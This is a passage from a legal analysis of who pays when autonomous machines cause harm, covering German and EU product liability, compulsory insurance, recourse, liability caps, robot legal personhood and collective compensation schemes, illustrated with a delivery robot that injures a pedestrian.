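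If the producer discloses everything and the turn remains unexplained, the claimant's best argument is that a delivery robot steering into a pedestrian on an ordinary pavement looks like an obvious malfunction. The producer will answer that its engineers found nothing wrong, and may offer the fleet's good safety record to rebut the presumption of defect. Under Wagner's test, that record is a strong defence of the design, but it is weak evidence if this robot did something its software was not meant to do, because a single machine can be faulty even when the fleet's average is good.

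If the court sees no obvious malfunction, the claimant can rely on the rule for complex cases. She could probably show easily that proof is excessively difficult. Showing that a defect is likely is harder when nobody knows why the robot turned, and Wagner doubted that a court would have any basis for judging this in such a situation. Causation should be easier to show, because a collision with a pedestrian is a typical result of a defect in the steering or in the detection of pedestrians.

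None of this helps her against the delivery firm, unless the firm also counts as a producer, for instance because it substantially modified the robot. She would have to prove the firm's fault under section 823. The AI liability proposal would hardly have changed that, since the firm followed the operating instructions and maintained the robot properly.

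## Insurance, recourse and compensation without a liable party

In Germany, the victim of a car accident seldom has to worry about whether the car's keeper can pay. Keepers must take out liability insurance before they use a car on public roads, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer generally has to pay the victim even if the keeper broke the terms of the policy. Some proposals would copy this arrangement for autonomous machines other than cars.

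### Motor insurance and recourse

The insurer compensates the victim but does not necessarily bear the final loss. If a defect in the car contributed to the accident, the producer is liable too, and the insurer can seek recourse, which means claiming some or all of the money back from the producer. The victim gains nothing from recourse, but without it, motorists would pay for the producer's mistakes through their premiums, and the producer would have less reason to avoid them.

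Insurance premiums give human drivers some reason to take care, since a careless driver loses the no-claims discount. Even so, Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, thinks that strict liability for car keepers in countries such as Germany mainly spreads risk and does little to reduce it. In a fully autonomous car, a discount for careful driving has no effect, because the keeper no longer drives.

Wagner argues that insurers should have full recourse against the producers of autonomous cars. Suppose a software defect causes an accident costing 20,000 euros, and the producer could have prevented it for 12,000 euros. If the insurer can recover only half, the producer pays 10,000 euros, which is less than the cost of prevention. With full recourse it pays 20,000 euros, so fixing the defect is cheaper. Wagner cites Spindler's 2015 article for this view, which is some evidence that the two agreed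 on it.

Even full recourse depends on product liability. The insurer has to prove a defect, and if it cannot, the loss stays with motorists as a group. But an insurer is a much stronger claimant than an injured pedestrian, because it can afford an expert and may have dozens of similar claims about the same model on file. The 2024 directive also lets whoever has taken over an injured person's rights bring the claim.

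Recourse gets harder when several companies contributed to the accident. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted each company to owe only its own share in recourse claims, unless some of them had supplied their products as a unit. Say an operator's insurer has paid 20,000 euros, and the operator's share is 20 per cent, the hardware producer's 50 per cent and the software producer's 30 per cent. If the two producers market the robot together, the insurer can recover their combined share of 16,000 euros from either of them. If they don't, it must collect 10,000 euros from the hardware producer and 6,000 from the software producer, and it loses the 6,000 if the software producer is insolvent.

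The 2024 directive lets a producer that builds a small company's software into its product agree by contract not to seek recourse against that company. This protects start-ups but weakens their incentive to write safe software.

### Compulsory insurance for operators

German law has no general duty to insure autonomous machines, and the expert group did not want one for every device. It considered compulsory insurance more suitable as the potential harm became more frequent or severe and as the operator became less likely to be able to compensate victims itself. A supermarket chain with a few cleaning robots could probably pay for a broken leg out of its own funds, but one serious accident could bankrupt a start-up with 200 delivery robots and hardly any capital.

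In *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), Zech worried that a business could put a risky activity into a company with few assets, take out the profits and let the company go bankrupt after an accident. Strict liability then does little to make the business careful, because it never expects to pay. Zech thinks compulsory insurance is best suited to small risks that occur in large numbers. The alternative is to make companies show in advance that they have enough money or cover, as German statutes on environmental liability and genetic engineering do.

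The European Parliament (2020) adopted a draft regulation that would have required frontend and backend operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance. Wagner wrote in 2021 that compulsory insurance for these operators "seems justified", but that it needs rules for cross-border victims. Motor insurance already has such rules. If a German car hits a French tourist in Aachen, she can settle her claim at home with a representative whom the German insurer must appoint in France. Without similar rules, a tourist injured by a robot would have to find out who insured it and pursue a foreign company in a foreign language.

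Wendehorst's own comments on insurance are mostly about who should have to buy it. She would require the provider that runs a self-driving car to take out the policy, and would exempt private owners and businesses with small office robots.

Zech has a different doubt about copying the motor model. There will be far more digital systems than cars, so a duty to insure each of them would be harder to administer. The premiums may also fall on the wrong people. Suppose a mapping company supplies bad data and several delivery robots hit pedestrians, but nobody can prove that the data caused the accidents. The robots' operators pay higher premiums, while the mapping company pays nothing and has no reason to improve its maps. Recourse against the mapping company would correct this only if the insurer could prove that the data were to blame.

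### Liability caps and insurability

The Parliament combined a duty to insure with limits on what an operator would have to pay under strict liability. Wagner compared these limits with the much higher German limits for automated driving.

| | Personal injury | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's draft of 2020 | 2 million euros | 1 million euros |
| German road traffic law, automated driving | 10 million euros | 2 million euros |

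A serious accident shows why he objects to the low limits. A young person who needs care costing 100,000 euros a year for fifty years has a loss of 5 million euros, before any discount for early payment. The German limit would cover this, but the Parliament's limit of 2 million euros would have left her with 3 million to find elsewhere. Victims of the same accident would also have had to share the 2 million, so three people with losses of 1.5 million euros each would have received about 667,000 euros each. Low limits also weaken incentives, because an operator whose liability is capped at 2 million euros has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs 2 million or 5 million.

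Zech supports caps on liability because insurers need to know the most they could lose, and he cites Spindler's 2019 chapter on the point. Autonomous systems make the worst case unusually hard to estimate because a faulty update can send 5,000 robots off course on the same morning. Human drivers mostly have accidents independently, so an insurer with a million policies can predict its yearly losses quite well. The German road traffic limits are also caps, so Wagner's objection to the Parliament's figures is compatible with Zech's reason for having a cap, provided the legislator sets it high enough.

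Zech also lists Spindler's 2019 chapter among the proposals for strict liability of producers. If Zech's reading is correct, Spindler's proposal would place at least part of the risk, and therefore the need for insurance, on the producer.

In its 2020 resolution, the Parliament acknowledged that the lack of data on AI risks made it difficult for insurers to develop suitable products. The 2024 directive did not make this easier. It does not oblige producers to insure, and it abolished the option of capping a producer's total liability for personal injuries caused by the same defect. Germany had used that option to set a cap of 85 million euros. Removing the cap helps victims when a defect injures many people, but only if the producer has enough assets or has voluntarily bought enough insurance. If the Parliament took up the call for strict liability in the 2025 study that Inside Privacy described,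 it would have to decide about caps and insurance again.

### The robot as a legal person

In its 2017 resolution, the Parliament had suggested that the Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run. Such a robot would resemble a limited company, which can own property and owe debts although it is not a human being. The robot would have its own assets or an insurance policy, and the victim would sue the robot. If it owned 10,000 euros and had no insurance, a pedestrian with a loss of 20,000 euros would get half.

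Wagner's main objection to treating robots as electronic persons is that it would shield the people who could have prevented the accident. The risk of losing its assets does not make a robot more careful, and its producer, who could make it safer, would no longer have to pay. In *Robot Liability*, Wagner (2018) argued that electronic persons would shift the cost of accidents from the producers who design the algorithms to users. Users would presumably have to provide the robot's assets or pay its premiums.

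Wagner made one concession, for unbundled products whose suppliers can blame each other. If a robot had its own insurance, the victim could claim in one place, and the insurer would bear the risk of seeking recourse against the hardware producer, the programmer or the user. Until such products became common, he wanted policymakers to concentrate on product liability.

The concession is an argument for insurance. A victim could get the same single point of contact, without the robot being a legal person, if the law required a policy for each robot and let her claim directly from the insurer, as it does with cars.

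Zech treats digital systems as tools, however complex and powerful they become, and sees no need to give up this view to regulate them. The expert group also thought legal personality unnecessary, because existing people and organisations can and should answer for the harm. The Parliament dropped the idea too, and its 2020 draft stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Zech cites a 2016 article by Spindler on legal personality but does not report its conclusion.

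### Compensation without proof of who caused the harm

Liability insurance pays only if the policyholder is liable. Zech is concerned about networks in which nobody can establish liability, or in which the only identifiable party had little to do with the harm. For example, delivery robots from several companies might constantly exchange their positions with each other and with a traffic platform. One of them knocks someone down after receiving false data, and no record shows where the data came from. Holding its operator liable would compensate the victim, but it would give whoever sent the data no reason to be more careful.

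Zech suggests that social insurance, modelled on the German statutory insurance for accidents at work, might cover such cases. The victim would only have to show that a type of system on a defined high-risk list was an essential condition of her injury, without proving a breach of duty or identifying a responsible company. The scheme would cover everyone, but only producers and professional operators would pay contributions, because they know enough about the risks to influence them. In return, they would no longer be liable to victims. A public body would run the scheme and could learn about risks that individual companies might not notice by collecting information about accidents.

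Sharing the costs of accidents weakens each company's incentive to prevent them. If fifty companies share all the costs equally, a company that prevents an accident costing 20,000 euros saves only 400 euros in contributions, so it has no financial reason to take a precaution that costs 1,000 euros. Zech would counter this by charging more for riskier classes of system, adding surcharges for certain kinds of misconduct and allowing recourse against companies that broke their duties. Recourse again requires proof of who caused the accident, but he points out that the insurer would be a more equal opponent for a technology company than an injured consumer is.

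This answers part of the objection. Risk classes need only statistics about types of system, so they work even when nobody can explain a particular accident, but they do not reward a company for being safer than others in its class. Where a cause is truly untraceable, though, liability would not have deterred the responsible company either, so replacing it would weaken deterrence less than it would for ordinary accidents, where the cause is clear. Zech accordingly treats the scheme as a long-term option to discuss, for a world in which people can no longer avoid digital systems. In the short term he would let the courts adapt duties of care and rules of proof, and in the medium term he would consider strict liability for clearly defined systems.

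The expert group wanted compensation funds to have a narrower role, protecting victims who were entitled to compensation under the liability rules but could not obtain it, for example because the machine was uninsured. Such a fund leaves the liability rules in place. The 2024 directive takes a position in between. It allows member states to compensate victims through existing or new schemes, preferably without public money, if nobody is liable under the directive for a defective product or the liable companies are insolvent.

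### The delivery robot with insurance

Suppose Germany made the delivery firm strictly liable for its robots and required it to insure them. Once the pedestrian proves that the robot ran into her, the firm's insurer owes the 20,000 euros, though in practice her health insurer would probably pay the hospital first and claim that part itself. The liability insurer can then seek recourse against the robot's producer, which means it, instead of the pedestrian, has to dispute the cause of the unexplained turn. The pedestrian keeps her money whatever the outcome. The producer bears the 20,000 euros if the insurer wins full recourse, but if the insurer loses and spreads the cost over policies for 4,000 robots, each policy becomes 5 euros more expensive.

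Under Zech's scheme she would claim from the public insurer if delivery robots were on the list. She would have no claim against the firm or the producer. Her payment would depend on how closely the legislator followed the scheme's model, German workplace accident insurance, which does not compensate pain and suffering. If 5,000 euros of her claim were for pain and suffering, an exact copy would pay her only the remaining 15,000. Zech writes that the scheme could cover all harm of the relevant kind, but to do so it would have to be more generous than its model.

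Under the workplace rules, an employer or colleague whom the law otherwise shields from liability faces recourse only for intent or gross negligence. There is no sign of either here, so the contributors would share the cost. If the robot had turned because of a false signal from another company's robot, and nobody could prove it, the delivery firm's liability insurer would bear the loss alone. In the collective scheme, the other company would at least have paid contributions too.
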